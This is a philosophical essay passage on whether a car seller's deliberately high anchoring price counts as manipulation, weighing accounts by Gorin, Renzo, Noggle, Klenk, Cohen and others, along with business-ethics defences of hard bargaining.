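Gorin and Massimo Renzo both reject the idea that manipulation must bypass a person's reasoning. Gorin's closest case to anchoring concerns a 90-year-old patient, Ms. Jackson, who insists on an expensive treatment. Her doctor thinks it futile, since she has at most six months to live, and has already decided not to provide it, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. He tells her that 10 percent of patients do not survive the treatment, knowing that she would react differently to hearing that 90 percent do. She decides that it is too risky and "refuses" it. Gorin finds it plausible that the doctor has manipulated her. He said nothing false, but he used an existing flaw in her thinking, so that her reasoning failed to serve her own ends.

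The seller in version B does much the same. The buyer's goal is to get the car cheaply, and the anchor makes her worse at pursuing it. But patients rely on doctors for advice. Ms. Jackson had every reason to take the doctor's choice of words as guidance, whereas a car buyer would be foolish to treat a stranger's asking price that way. Someone who condemns the doctor may be thinking of his duty to advise her, which the seller doesn't have.

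Gorin later gave a full definition, which Cohen quotes and criticizes. A person manipulates someone into doing something if he influences her deliberately, without coercion, and any of these conditions holds:

- he believes she lacks sufficient reason to do it
- he believes she has sufficient reason, but that is not what motivates him
- her sufficient reason does motivate him, but he deliberately leads her to act on a different one
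- he exploits means of influence that do not reliably track reasons

The condition about motives applies to version B, but only because it applies to nearly all commerce. The seller may well believe that the buyer has good reason to buy his car, but he is selling it for the money. The same is true of the seller who opens high out of habit, and of a shopkeeper selling bread. Cohen objects that if people are as self-interested as many thinkers have supposed, the definition counts almost all good advice as manipulation.

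The condition about means is more useful for singling out version B. An asking price can carry information, but a number chosen to anchor the buyer would influence her whether or not it reflected the car's value. Cohen replies that a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder doesn't track reasons either, and nobody calls it manipulative. That example seems to weaken the definition more than the case for calling version B manipulative, because the pat isn't meant to affect the colleague's answer to any question, while the anchor is meant to affect the buyer's judgment of what to pay.

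Cohen's subtler complaint is that Gorin's definition gives no way to decide which condition applies in a given case. He imagines that David hopes to meet a friend of Dina's at a party. If Dina asks David whether she should go, and he truthfully mentions people who would be useful to her, his private hope hardly matters. If David approaches Dina himself, knowing that she is interested in him, and gives her the same good reason, he seems manipulative. The definition doesn't account for who started the conversation. In a car sale, the buyer usually asks the price, and the seller has to answer with some number.

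Renzo's account (2025), which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, fits version B better than any other when anchoring works by selective recall. For Renzo, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The manipulator needs her to deliberate because he uses her deliberation. When a buyer sets out honestly to judge the car and finds herself dwelling on the new tires, her own deliberation helps the seller.

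The encyclopedia raises the question of which reasons are supposed to matter. This is difficult to answer in bargaining, because the buyer's reasons do not determine one correct price. Any price below $9,000 is better for her than no deal, so paying $7,800 is consistent with her reasons. Renzo can reply that she pays it for the wrong reason. She raised her counteroffer from $6,200 to $7,000 because of a number in her head that gave her no information about the car.

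A seller might protest that he had to name some price, and that $8,000 would have been an anchor too. Defenders of nudges, which are subtle and non-coercive ways of steering people's choices, argue similarly that a doctor has to describe the risks of an operation somehow. The encyclopedia answers with a story about Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't help bumping into people. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse bumping the rival on purpose. The story shows why a habitual high opening and a calculated one might deserve different judgments even when they cost the buyer the same. It doesn't show that the calculated one is wrong, because everyone agrees that Jones shouldn't have pushed his rival off the train, but people disagree about whether a seller may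 push up a buyer's estimate.

### Trickery and the price the seller believes in

Other philosophers treat manipulation as similar to lying. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. In her words, he is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers".

Mills's definition reverses the usual significance of how an anchor works. Suppose the buyer takes $10,000 as evidence that the car is in unusually good condition. Nothing has bypassed her reasoning, so a bypassing account doesn't count the seller as a manipulator. On Mills's account he may well be one, if he knows the figure is inflated and expects her to read it as a sign of quality. If the figure instead only makes $7,000 feel modest, he has offered her no reason, good or bad, so Mills's definition doesn't apply.

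Gorin objects that people can also manipulate others by giving them good reasons. He describes someone who gives a friend only sound advice for two months so that the friend will later believe an enormous lie, but who has to leave the country before telling it. Gorin thinks the friend has still been the target of manipulation, despite receiving only good reasons. On that view, a seller who truthfully pointed out the new tires as part of a larger scheme might also be manipulating the buyer. Mills could keep her definition by replying that the two months of advice were only preparation for manipulation.

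Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) widened the idea of manipulation from bad reasons to bad states of mind. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. Beliefs should be true, for instance, and a person should attend to what is relevant. The standard is the manipulator's own view of the ideal, just as a person lies by saying what he believes to be false, even if it turns out to be true.

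So the verdict on version B depends on what the seller thinks the car is worth. Suppose the buyer would consider $7,000 fair after an $8,000 opening and $7,800 fair after a $10,000 opening, and the seller expects this.

| What the seller thinks the car is worth | Her error after the $8,000 opening, as he sees it | Her error after the $10,000 opening, as he sees it |
|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | $0 | $800 too high |
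| $7,400 | $400 too low | $400 too high |
| $8,000 | $1,000 too low | $200 too low |

The seller is leading the buyer astray if he thinks the car is worth $7,000. But if he thinks it is worth $8,000, the higher anchor brings her closer to what he believes is the truth, and Noggle would class that as non-manipulative influence. The dividing line is $7,400, halfway between her two estimates. The seller does not have to believe that $10,000 is a defensible valuation, only that it leaves her with a more accurate estimate than she would otherwise have had.

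Noggle accepts that, on his account, sincere people don't manipulate, however wrong they are. He applies this even to sincere advertisers, though he wonders whether any exist. He also admits that outsiders can seldom tell who is sincere, so he would rather encourage people to examine their own motives than blame and punish them. The buyer can't tell either, because an honest owner who overrates his car and a schemer who knows its value would both ask her for $10,000.

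Many people will think the $8,000 seller is acquitted too easily, because he still uses a trick to get her there. Cohen argues that a method can be manipulative even when it leaves someone with an appropriate state of mind, as when a critic "rubs in" guilt that the other person ought to feel. Noggle answers that the same non-rational methods serve good purposes elsewhere. He doesn't consider it manipulation, for example, when a therapist uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs about what there is reason to do. The comparison makes the seller look better than he should, because he profits from the trick.

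Noggle's definition also doesn't cover a seller who has no opinion about what the car is worth. He isn't trying to lead the buyer away from the truth, because he hasn't asked himself what it is.

Anne Barnhill (2014) keeps the idea of falling short of an ideal and adds that the result must typically or probably be against the target's self-interest. Version B seems to meet this condition, since the higher anchor costs the buyer $800. Her interest while bargaining is in a lower price, so a tactic that raises it works against her even though she still gains $1,200 from the sale. Barnhill's wording, as the encyclopedia quotes it, does not include intention, so the habitual high opening in version A might count as manipulation too, which many would find hard to accept.

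In a 2025 book, Noggle restated his view as the Mistake Account, on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. On this view, it matters morally whether anchoring is an error. The buyer makes a mistake if she overestimates what such cars sell for. If she splits the difference, she may have no false belief. And if, as Lieder and colleagues argue, she stops adjusting because more thought isn't worth the effort, she reaches a wrong figure by a sensible procedure. It's unclear whether that is the kind of mistake the account requires.

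Cohen doubts that the badness of mistakes can explain why manipulation is bad. A buyer who misreads the odometer and overpays by $800 has made an error of the same size, but nobody has wronged her. Noggle's defenders can reply that in version B another person caused the error and profits from it, but then the buyer resents being used more than being mistaken.

### Weakness, carelessness and matters of degree

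Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, one of the simplest, is that manipulation is influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Unlike a seller who opens high from habit, the seller in version B supposes that the buyer is prone to anchoring and plays on it.

Rudinow's treatment of deception complicates this. Todd recounts Rudinow's example of a man at a fork in the road who sends travellers to Minsk when they ask the way to Pinsk. Rudinow thinks this man deceives without manipulating, because he exploits a goal the travellers already have instead of giving them a new one. The car buyer also keeps her original goal of buying the car cheaply, although the anchor has changed what she regards as cheap. Todd doubts that goals are what distinguish manipulation from deception. If the man instead said that an accident had closed the road to Pinsk, he would change the travellers' goal by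 deception, and they would still feel duped more than manipulated. Todd suspects that manipulation takes a certain sophistication. Using published research on anchoring to choose a number is at least more sophisticated than giving false directions.

On Klenk's account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and doesn't care whether his method shows that person any reasons for it. The seller in version B fits this definition because he would have named $10,000 whether or not the figure gave the buyer any information. He fits it even if he has no opinion about the car's value, a case that Noggle's 1996 definition misses.

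In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk doesn't object to self-interest as such. In one example, a marketer puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a medicine. The marketer can be indifferent to the readers' aims and still not manipulate them. By the same reasoning, a seller who shows a buyer the car's service record, and wouldn't do so if it weren't informative, can seek the highest possible price without manipulating the buyer.

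The definition is very broad, however. The seller who opens high from habit doesn't care whether his figure shows the buyer any reasons either, so version A counts as manipulation, and so does most strategic haggling. Klenk accepts this because the definition isn't meant to settle what is wrong. Parents manipulate small children and lovers manipulate each other, often acceptably. In Klenk's view, manipulation is wrong only where the norms of the situation call for persuasion instead, so whether the seller acts wrongly depends on the norms of haggling. Calling him manipulative in this sense is therefore a much weaker accusation than the buyer would take it to be.

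Instead of an ordinary definition, Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, gives a cluster of ten criteria. None is necessary, and an act is a clearer case of manipulation the more of them it meets. Version B meets several fairly plainly. The seller intends to work on the buyer's judgment, gets into her head, exploits a psychological vulnerability and acts for his own sake, and she loses $800. The mechanism isn't transparent to her. Whether he subverts her rational control depends, again, on how the anchor works. Version B fits other criteria less well. The intention need not be very intense, she is hardly a pawn in a grand plan, and she expects a seller to try to influence the price, whereas manipulation typically departs from what people expect.

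Version A doesn't meet the criteria that require the seller to intend to influence the buyer's thinking, which leaves little beyond his self-interest, her loss and an influence she doesn't notice. Version C adds a lie, but Cohen doesn't think every lie is manipulation. He describes a grumpy man who falsely tells a passerby that he doesn't know whether the street leads to the market, just to avoid a conversation. The seller's lie about the two comparable cars is more calculated, since it makes the anchor look like evidence.

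The ten criteria come with no rule for weighing them, so a critic may object that they give the buyer no answer. Cohen would reply that the concept of manipulation has no precise boundary, so an exact answer would be false. Barnhill has similarly suggested that applied ethicists often do better to identify the feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether that feature is objectionable.

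The table shows whether each account would class the seller's behaviour as manipulation, whether or not it is wrong.

| Account | A: high from habit | B: chosen for its pull | C: B plus a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal bypassing | No | No | No |
| Susser and colleagues | Probably not | Yes, if an unseen mechanism is enough | Yes |
| Strudler | No | For the part of the pull that awareness would remove | Yes |
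| Gorin | Only because he wants the money | Yes | Yes |
| Renzo | No | Yes, unless she responds to real evidence | Yes |
| Mills | No | Only if he passes off the price as a reason he knows is bad | Yes |
| Noggle, 1996 | No | Only if he thinks he is leading her away from the right figure | Yes |
| Barnhill | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Noggle, 2025 | Possibly | Yes, if anchoring makes her err | Yes |
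| Rudinow | No | Yes, on a plain reading | Yes |
| Klenk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohen | Weakly | To a fair degree | More clearly |

Counting the accounts that class version B as manipulation would prove little, since several of them build on one another. The conditions under which they do so are more informative. On most of the accounts, the seller manipulates the buyer if he thinks his figure is absurd and counts on it to distort her sense of proportion. If he believes in his figure and she reads it as evidence, he manipulates her on very few accounts besides Klenk's. The original description of version B doesn't distinguish these two cases, and neither do most of the experiments.

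### What would make it wrong?

Calling version B manipulation leaves open why it is wrong. Harm can't be the reason, because the habitual high opening costs the buyer just as much. A more common answer is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to run her life as she sees fit.

Sarah Buss (2005) rejects this explanation, and her argument applies closely to haggling. She points out that manipulation doesn't take away its victim's power to choose. It usually depends on her choosing, as the seller needs the buyer to decide for herself to buy the car. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would refuse to be subject to manipulation. She thinks much of it is harmless or even valuable, and her main example is romance, which she thinks may require some.

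The encyclopedia offers two replies. The first is that autonomy might include being able to achieve the ends one has chosen, which false beliefs can prevent even when the choice itself is free. The buyer chose to look for a bargain and got less of one than she believes. But any hard bargainer has this effect on her, including one who refuses to go below $7,800. The second reply is that any manipulation an autonomous person would accept is not the wrongful kind. This preserves the link between autonomy and wrongness, but it may excuse the seller if a sensible buyer would accept anchoring as part of haggling, on the understanding that she could do it too.

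A different explanation draws on Kant's view that it is wrong to treat a person merely as a means. Renzo develops it by arguing that a manipulator turns someone's own agency against her and makes it serve his ends. This explains what the buyer might resent about version B even if the sum were $8 instead of $800. But Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, rejects the claim that manipulation always involves disrespect.

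Gibert thinks all these explanations misidentify what makes manipulation wrong. On her Reductive View, as Parmer quotes it, manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it influences someone's practical reasoning, other than by giving them more reasons, in a way that infringes some other right they have against interference. She adds in her abstract, on Soziopolis, that these are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. If she is right, anyone who condemns version B has to name the right that the seller infringes.

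It can't be a right to the $800. The seller could have said honestly that he would take no less than $7,800, and the buyer, whose limit is $9,000, would have had no claim to a lower price. A right not to be lied to would explain what is wrong with version C but would not apply to version B.

A right not to be misled is more promising. Gibert appeals to one in a case where Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says this violates Tom's right not to be misled. The seller in version B might violate the buyer's right too, if he expected her to conclude from his price that the car is better than it is. But in the original example, the buyer draws no conclusions from the price, and it affects her without misleading her about anything in particular.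 The right would then protect her only when anchoring engages her reasoning rather than bypassing it.

A broader right against interference with one's mind, the subject of a 2026 book by Thomas Douglas, might fill that gap. If applied to prices, this right would need limits, because otherwise wearing cologne or an interview suit would infringe it too. If it turned out to be simply a right not to be manipulated, Gibert couldn't use it, because she thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some *other* right.

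Parmer objects that granting people a right not to be misled while denying them a right not to be manipulated looks arbitrary without a general theory of such rights, which Gibert doesn't offer. Gibert would also have to explain why people so often complain specifically of being manipulated, if manipulation itself never wrongs them. Parmer objects to her examples too. They come largely from sales, negotiation, courtrooms and games, where people already disagree about which tactics are acceptable, so Gibert's intuition that the saleswoman with the suits does nothing wrong will not persuade anyone who doubts it. Even if the saleswoman's tactic is permissible, Parmer argues, that may be because the conventions of competition make an exception for it, and manipulation could still be wrong by default everywhere else.

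## The moral case for hard bargaining and its limits

Business ethicists have argued for more than fifty years over whether competition allows exceptions to ordinary morality, as Parmer suggests it might. The debate is mostly about one tactic, lying about one's reservation price. Carson (1993), in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, imagines a man who tells a buyer that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest price he will take for his house, though he would accept $80,000. The car seller would be doing the same if he said he couldn't go below $8,000.

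An argument that excuses lying about one's limit might not excuse the high opening in version B, even though the seller there tells no such lie. A buyer can protect herself against a lie by not believing it, but disbelief protects her much less against an anchor.

### Poker and its rules

In 1968, Albert Carr compared business to poker, where players need cunning and concealment and nobody thinks worse of them for it. He wrote that business has "game ethics", different from the ethics of religion, and that bluffing in business reflects no more on a person's morality than bluffing at cards. *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* (Lee, 2006) collects the key passages.

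Carson finds the comparison misleading because poker players mostly bluff without words. They raise the stakes on a weak hand or look pleased with a bad card, whereas business people often bluff by making false statements. This objection supports the seller's case in version B, since the $10,000 opening is much more like a raise than a lie. In this respect, poker is a better analogy for anchoring than for the false statements that Carr's critics usually discuss.

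Dees and Cramton (1991), in *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier*, point out that the rules of a game do not by themselves excuse what its players do. Two people who invented a game of throwing knives from a tenth-floor window into a busy street would still be to blame, even if they followed its rules. Ordinary games are innocent because they leave bystanders alone, do the players little harm, have rules that everyone knows, let people join and leave freely, and match players of similar strength or give the weaker one a handicap. Haggling over a souvenir in a bazaar meets these conditions, but Dees and Cramton list buying a car among the negotiations that do not.

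Version B does worst on the requirement that everyone know the rules, because a buyer may know that sellers ask for too much without knowing that some choose the figure to sway her judgment. *The Moral Poker Face* makes the same objection to bluffing in everyday life, where people often don't know, as poker players do, that bluffing is part of the game.

*Ethical Bedrock Under a Changing Negotiation Landscape* (Gibson, 2017) notes that poker players may bluff but may not mark the cards or play with a confederate. A marked card reveals what the game is supposed to hide, and the other players can't protect themselves by playing well. The seller in version B doesn't know that the buyer's limit is $9,000, so he hasn't seen her cards. He is more like a player who has read that beginners call too many large bets and so bets large against them. Most poker players would call that good play, but the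 beginner at least knows that her opponents are trying to make her misjudge, and the buyer may not.

### Consent, and what remains without lying

People who use the poker analogy usually assume that anyone who sits down to bargain has consented to the rules. In *A Lie Is a Lie* (2021), Sherwood rejects this argument and every other reason for treating lies in business more leniently than lies elsewhere.

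In Sherwood's example, a salesman named Zach tells a regular customer that his boss will not permit a discount on a packaging machine. In fact, she wants to place the machine with a customer even if they must nearly give it away. Sherwood argues that if both men had tacitly agreed that such statements might be lies, making the agreement explicit should do no harm. But then Zach would have to say that his boss will not allow a discount and that this may or may not be true. The customer would learn nothing from that, so Zach's lie can work only if the customer has not agreed to it.

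Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, uses a parlour game called Liar, Liar to argue that people can consent to being told some lies, even if they can't consent to a particular lie already pointed out to them. Players score points by deceiving one another about their own lives. They have all agreed to this, and the lies still work because nobody knows which statements are false.

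An opening offer passes Sherwood's test more easily than a lie does. The seller could say, "I'm asking $10,000, and I chose a high number because it will probably raise your idea of a fair price," and the buyer could still accept. The experiments on warnings suggest that the figure would still influence her considerably. The tactic therefore doesn't depend on secrecy, which seems to count in the seller's favour, since philosophers from Kant to Rawls have held that a decent policy must be able to survive publicity. But an announced anchor keeps working partly because the buyer can't protect herself against it, as she could against an announced lie, so its continued effect doesn't show that she has agreed to it.

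Sherwood also denies that people have actually consented. A commuter who has to cross a dangerous neighbourhood knows that someone may mug her, but she doesn't consent to it. Sherwood concedes that tourists in a bazaar come close to consenting, but excludes essential purchases such as food, housing and basic transport. That exclusion would cover a woman who needs a car to get to work.

Strudler agrees that negotiators don't generally consent to lies, because consenting to an activity doesn't mean consenting to its ugly aspects. Someone desperate for a lift may get into a car with a man who sometimes drives drunk, and still have a legitimate complaint if he is drunk and crashes. Consent to anchoring is even less likely, because a buyer who has never heard of the effect can't agree to it.

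The practical defence of lying is that negotiators cannot avoid it. If the customer asks Zach whether this is his best price, an honest answer gives away his position. Sherwood replies that experienced negotiators avoid the problem by never discussing "best" or "final" prices. They keep their limits to themselves and exchange offers and counteroffers, none of which is a lie.

So even this strict critic of business lying recommends the practice in which anchoring takes place. However, Sherwood's reason for permitting silence doesn't fully cover version B. Sherwood argues, in Kantian terms, that a liar uses another person merely as a means, while someone who withholds information only refuses to be useful. The seller in version B tells no lie, but he does more than refuse to be useful, because he influences the buyer's judgment. Sherwood limits the argument to active lies and sets aside subtler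 deception, so the objections neither condemn nor clear version B.

Some negotiators also say that they owe it to their clients or employers to lie for them. Sherwood answers that people cannot gain a permission they lack by hiring an agent. If that is right, the seller in version D gains no extra permission by letting someone or something else set the opening figure.

### Self-defence

Carson defends bluffing by arguing that a false statement about one's bargaining position is rarely a lie, because in this society nobody guarantees the truth of such statements. He also argues that misstating one's position is usually permissible when there is good reason to think the other side is doing the same, and usually wrong otherwise.

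The second argument treats bluffing as self-defence, and Sherwood thinks this defence almost never applies. A customer's lie can't hurt Zach if he knows it is a lie, because he won't believe it. If it hurts him, he probably didn't recognize it and so had no grounds for lying back. Carson replies that a false claim can do damage even when the listener disbelieves it. A trusting person may take it seriously for a few minutes, panic and make a rash offer, or give away how badly he wants the deal. Sherwood considers such cases marginal, and reports that Carson later conceded that self-defence seldom justifies lying.

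Research on anchoring makes Carson's reply much stronger. Numbers influenced De Haan and Linde's Producers and Wilson's students even when they had good reason to be on guard, so a buyer can recognize the tactic, reject the figure and still lose money because of it.

Sherwood also doubts that lying in return would undo the damage of a lie. But a low counteroffer can undo some of the damage from a high opening, at least where the two sides tend to split the difference. If self-defence justifies any bargaining tactic, it should justify a low counteroffer to a high opening.

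The seller has a weaker claim because he moves first. Carson lets negotiators assume that the other side's statements about its position are false, but only if it has made such statements. He also thinks it wrong to take advantage of an unusually honest or naive partner. Sherwood cites the philosopher Joseph Heath's warning that the excuse "our competitors were doing it" easily becomes "they were going to do it". A seller who opens at $10,000 because he expects the buyer to lowball him is relying on the second excuse.

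Still, candour can cost the seller money. Suppose he thinks $7,000 is a fair price and says so at once. If the buyer offers $6,200 and they split the difference, he gets $6,600. That is $400 less than he thinks is fair, and the buyer may not have noticed that he was being candid.

### Bargaining without trust

Under Dees and Cramton's Mutual Trust Principle, it is unfair to require someone to take a significant risk or make a significant sacrifice for the sake of other people's interests or rights if he has no reasonable grounds for trusting them to do the same. Under their Efficacy Principle, it is also unfair if the sacrifice would probably do no good, or would benefit only people who would not make it themselves. For example, a seller who asks for exactly what he will accept and then refuses to budge may strike the buyer as stubborn rather than honest.

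The idea comes from Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people had little reason to restrain themselves without a power to enforce agreements. Dees and Cramton think society has only partly escaped this condition, and they call the limit of that escape the "moral frontier." Lies about reservation prices fall beyond it because hardly anyone can detect them. Even a rule that made lawyers hand over their clients' written instructions would fail, since a client willing to settle for $50,000 could demand $75,000 in writing and tell the lawyer the real figure in private.

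A negotiator's reason for choosing an opening price is at least as hard to verify. One person may ask $10,000 out of a habit of haggling and another because he has read about the psychology of anchoring, and no outsider could tell which was which. A seller therefore has little basis for trusting strangers not to anchor him.

Suppose again that the seller considers $7,000 fair and expects a counteroffer of $6,200. Asking $7,800 would be enough to bring the midpoint to $7,000. The other $2,200 of his $10,000 opening doesn't protect him from anything he has reason to expect. The lack of trust justifies leaving room to come down, but it doesn't obviously justify choosing a figure to exploit the buyer's bias.

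Strudler objected that the principle would let people do anything to an opponent, however horrible. Sherwood extends the point to unprovoked assault, asking whether I may hit you first if I have no evidence that you won't hit me. Dees and Cramton could answer that laws and witnesses give people fairly good grounds for trusting strangers not to hit them. They also forbid negotiators to extend hostile tactics to areas where they aren't already used, and propose that people take modest risks to build trust where it is weak. They present the Mutual Trust view as a coherent version of how many practitioners already think, not as a recommendation.

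They allow two exceptions even among people who bargain hard. One is a special relationship of trust, such as friendship or a professional duty of care, which is why Ms. Jackson's doctor may not steer her with percentages even if a car seller may. This exception could also apply to the seller if the buyer told him she knew nothing about cars and asked for his honest opinion, and he agreed to give it.

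The other exception protects people at a serious disadvantage, though Dees and Cramton don't say how serious it must be. If ignorance of anchoring were enough, the exception would cover most buyers and leave little of the rule. A buyer who is confused, desperate or unable to follow the figures is a clearer case. Separately, they say the lack of trust does not excuse shrewd bargaining against people the bargainer knows to be naive, because their naivety gives him grounds to trust them.

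### Whose fact is it?

Dees and Cramton use two questions to decide which facts a negotiator may withhold. The first is whether the fact affects what the item is worth to both parties (common value) or only to the person who knows it (private value). The second is whether that person has superior means of knowledge, meaning she is in a position to know something the other side would find hard to discover.

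| Type of fact | Example | What the seller owes the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Common value, superior means of knowledge | Hidden termites in a house | To disclose it |
| Common value, no superior means | Water damage on the leg of an antique chest, visible to anyone who looks | Not to lie about it or hide it, though she need not point it out |
| Private value, superior means | How soon the seller needs to sell, or her lowest price | Neither disclosure nor, between evenly matched strangers, the truth |

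The fourth combination is empty, because people always know their own limits better than strangers do. The table describes common moral judgments but doesn't explain them. A seller who falsely says "I'm in no hurry to sell" might cost a house buyer as much as one who hides a plumbing fault, yet few people condemn the first seller. Dees and Cramton use the Mutual Trust view to explain this difference in judgment.

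The invented sales of similar cars in Version C concern the car's common value, and lying about common value is wrong whether or not the buyer could have checked. Carson recalls a similar trick. While he and his wife were haggling in a car showroom, a second salesman dialled a number, and their own salesman answered his telephone and loudly discussed a $3,500 offer for the same car with a "Mr. Smith". If Mr. Smith was invented, the salesmen were deceiving the couple about the demand for the car and not just about their own limit.

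Version B is harder. The seller knows that the $10,000 figure will tend to raise the buyer's idea of a fair price. This knowledge is about the buyer's mind, not about the car or what it is worth to the seller, and Dees and Cramton have no category for it.

One could class the seller's knowledge of anchoring with private value, since it doesn't change what the car is worth and nobody could prove he had it. He would then have no duty to tell the buyer about it. But people tolerate secrecy about limits partly because each side has one to protect, and revealing it invites the other to take the whole surplus. If the seller explained anchoring to the buyer, he would lose an advantage, but she still wouldn't know that he would accept $6,000.

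It seems better to focus on her estimate of what such cars sell for, since that is what the anchor distorts. That is a question of common value, and she can consult both price guides and research on anchoring. She is like the customer who never looked at the leg of the chest. The seller doesn't have to teach her psychology, but he mustn't obstruct her, for instance by saying that price guides are worthless or that opening figures never affect anyone.

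This comparison no longer holds if the seller knows something about her in particular. She can read that anchors move people on average, but she can't observe how far one has moved her. De Haan and Linde found that some people were consistently easier to move than others. A seller who had measured her susceptibility would know something she could not discover with reasonable effort. This would be more like the homeowner's knowledge of the termites, where the duty to disclose is strongest.

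The table includes only facts that would matter to the other side if they knew them. Job applicants in Thorsteinson's study were more willing to negotiate once they suspected a tactic, but their average counteroffer hardly changed. Disclosure might therefore have more effect on whether a buyer bargains than on how much she offers.

### Assuming the risk

Strudler replaces consent with assumption of risk. In his example, Puritanical Paolo disapproves of bluffing and joins a poker game after telling the other players that he doesn't consent to being bluffed. They laugh and go on playing. Strudler holds that they do nothing wrong when they bluff him, because Paolo has knowingly and voluntarily exposed himself to the risk, and it would be unfair to make the others change their game for him.

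Both conditions are necessary. Strudler describes a factory worker, Ida, who knowingly disables a flimsy safety device and is hurt by the machine. If management could easily have installed a better device, he thinks it unfair to make her bear the loss, even though she knew the danger. If the device was sound and she disabled it only through extraordinary persistence, she did assume the risk.

Strudler thinks that people who bargain with a car dealer normally assume the risk of lies about reservation prices, because such lies help to solve a shared problem. Both sides want to know whether a deal is possible, but whoever reveals a limit first invites the other to press for it. Bluffing lets them reveal their limits gradually. Strudler recalls a taxi driver in Madrid who feigned shock at his ten boxes and said he could not carry them. Strudler took him at his word, paid the fare on the meter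 and said he would find another way. He realized that the driver had meant to negotiate a higher fare only when the man complained that there was no reasoning with him. By then Strudler was too perplexed to continue, and the driver left.

Sherwood draws the opposite lesson from this story, because a lie prevented a useful deal. Suppose Zach's customer would pay 90 percent of the list price and Zach's company would accept 75 percent. If Zach insists that he can give no discount, the customer claims he can pay only 70 percent, and each believes the other, they will see a 30-point gap where there is actually a 15-point overlap.

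A high opening can also lose a sale, but it is less likely to make the buyer think a lower price is impossible, because an offer doesn't rule one out. The buyer also learns from it that the car is for sale and roughly how much the seller would like for it. But the figure is less informative when the seller chooses it for its anchoring effect. In Maastricht, the numbers that informed Retailers chose had no reliable relation to the retail price. So deliberate anchoring lacks the benefit that, in Strudler's view, makes bluffing fair.

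He also argues that bluffing is fair because both sides can do it. Anyone can open high or low, but only someone who knows about anchoring can choose a figure for its anchoring effect or prepare for the other side's anchor. Strudler calls it predation when a bargainer takes unfair advantage of knowing the other side's limit while hiding his own. A similar worry arises when one bargainer knows about the other's bias and the other does not.

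The argument still depends on what a buyer must know to assume the risk. A footballer who knows that opponents may tackle him assumes the risk of a broken leg without understanding how bones break. Similarly, a buyer who knows that haggling can cost her money might assume the risk of losing $800 without understanding how it happens. But the footballer knows enough to protect himself with shin guards. A buyer who thinks the only danger is agreeing to $10,000 will feel safe once she has refused it, even though the figure may already have affected her counteroffer.

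### Three buyers

The defences of hard bargaining depend on what the other person knows. Suppose three women come to see the car on different days. Each would pay up to $9,000, and the seller plans to open at $10,000 to pull the final price up.

The first woman teaches psychology and lectures on anchoring every autumn. She may not approve of the tactic, but she knows the risk and how to reduce it. She can look up prices, think about what the seller will do if she leaves, or name a low figure before he speaks. Assumption of risk therefore fits her well. The seller also has no reason to trust her not to anchor him, so the Mutual Trust Principle applies. His anchor will probably still influence her, since her expertise is in psychology rather than used cars. If she pays $7,800, she may well regret it, but it is hard to see how he has wronged her.

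The next visitor, roughly the buyer in the original example, has haggled all her life and knows that sellers ask for more than they expect to get. Convention allows the high price, which doesn't surprise her, and her habit of offering too little gives the seller a reason to leave room to come down. But she has never heard of anchoring and doesn't know that a price she has dismissed as absurd can still raise her counteroffer.

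Whether she has assumed that risk depends on Strudler's fairness condition, and the market for the car affects whether that condition is met. If the car is a common model, she could find the usual price in half an hour, which would weaken the anchor even though she doesn't know it exists. She is then like Ida with a sound safety device, and the defence largely succeeds. If the car is unusual and has few comparable sales, ordinary care protects her much less, and a seller who relies on her ignorance has a weaker defence.

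The last visitor is a student buying her first car, who thinks asking prices are fixed. If the seller asks $10,000, she will apologize and leave, and they will lose a deal with a total surplus of $3,000. If he asks $8,900, she will pay it, and he will get $2,900 of that surplus. Carson, Dees and Cramton, and Strudler all refuse to excuse sharp tactics against someone like her. But her main problem is that she doesn't know she can bargain, not that the seller is anchoring. A seller who asked $8,900 out of habit would gain just as much, and either seller could largely fix the problem by telling her that the price is negotiable.

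| Defence | Psychology teacher | Lifelong haggler | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention, as in poker | Yes | For the high figure, less clearly for the unseen pull | No |
| Consent | Only if she accepts the tactic and doesn't just expect it | No | No |
| Self-defence | Once she has anchored him | Only to offset her low offers | No |
| Lack of mutual trust | Yes | Only to offset her low offers | No |
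| Assumption of risk | Yes | If she could easily check prices | No |
| An offer is not a lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last defence holds for everyone but answers only the charge of lying.

The seller may not know which of these women he is dealing with. Dees and Cramton excuse him unless he *knows* that the other person is naive. Strudler is stricter, saying that a sophisticated negotiator risks wronging a naive one and should avoid that risk. If the student asks, "Is that what they usually cost?", the seller has enough warning under either view that she is naive.

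### Is bias just a difference in skill?

A seller might reply that resistance to anchoring is one more bargaining ability in which people differ, like patience, memory and nerve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) observes that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in an opponent's defence. Chess players also set traps that work only if the opponent misjudges the position, so leading someone into error can't always be wrong.

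But the car buyer, unlike a chess player, has not come to test their judgment against an opponent's. Dees and Cramton make a similar point about pay, saying that if a shrewd bargainer gets a higher salary than her less shrewd colleagues, that may be acceptable when bargaining is part of her job but otherwise seems unfair. The appeal to skill is therefore more convincing between two professional car dealers than between the seller and the student.

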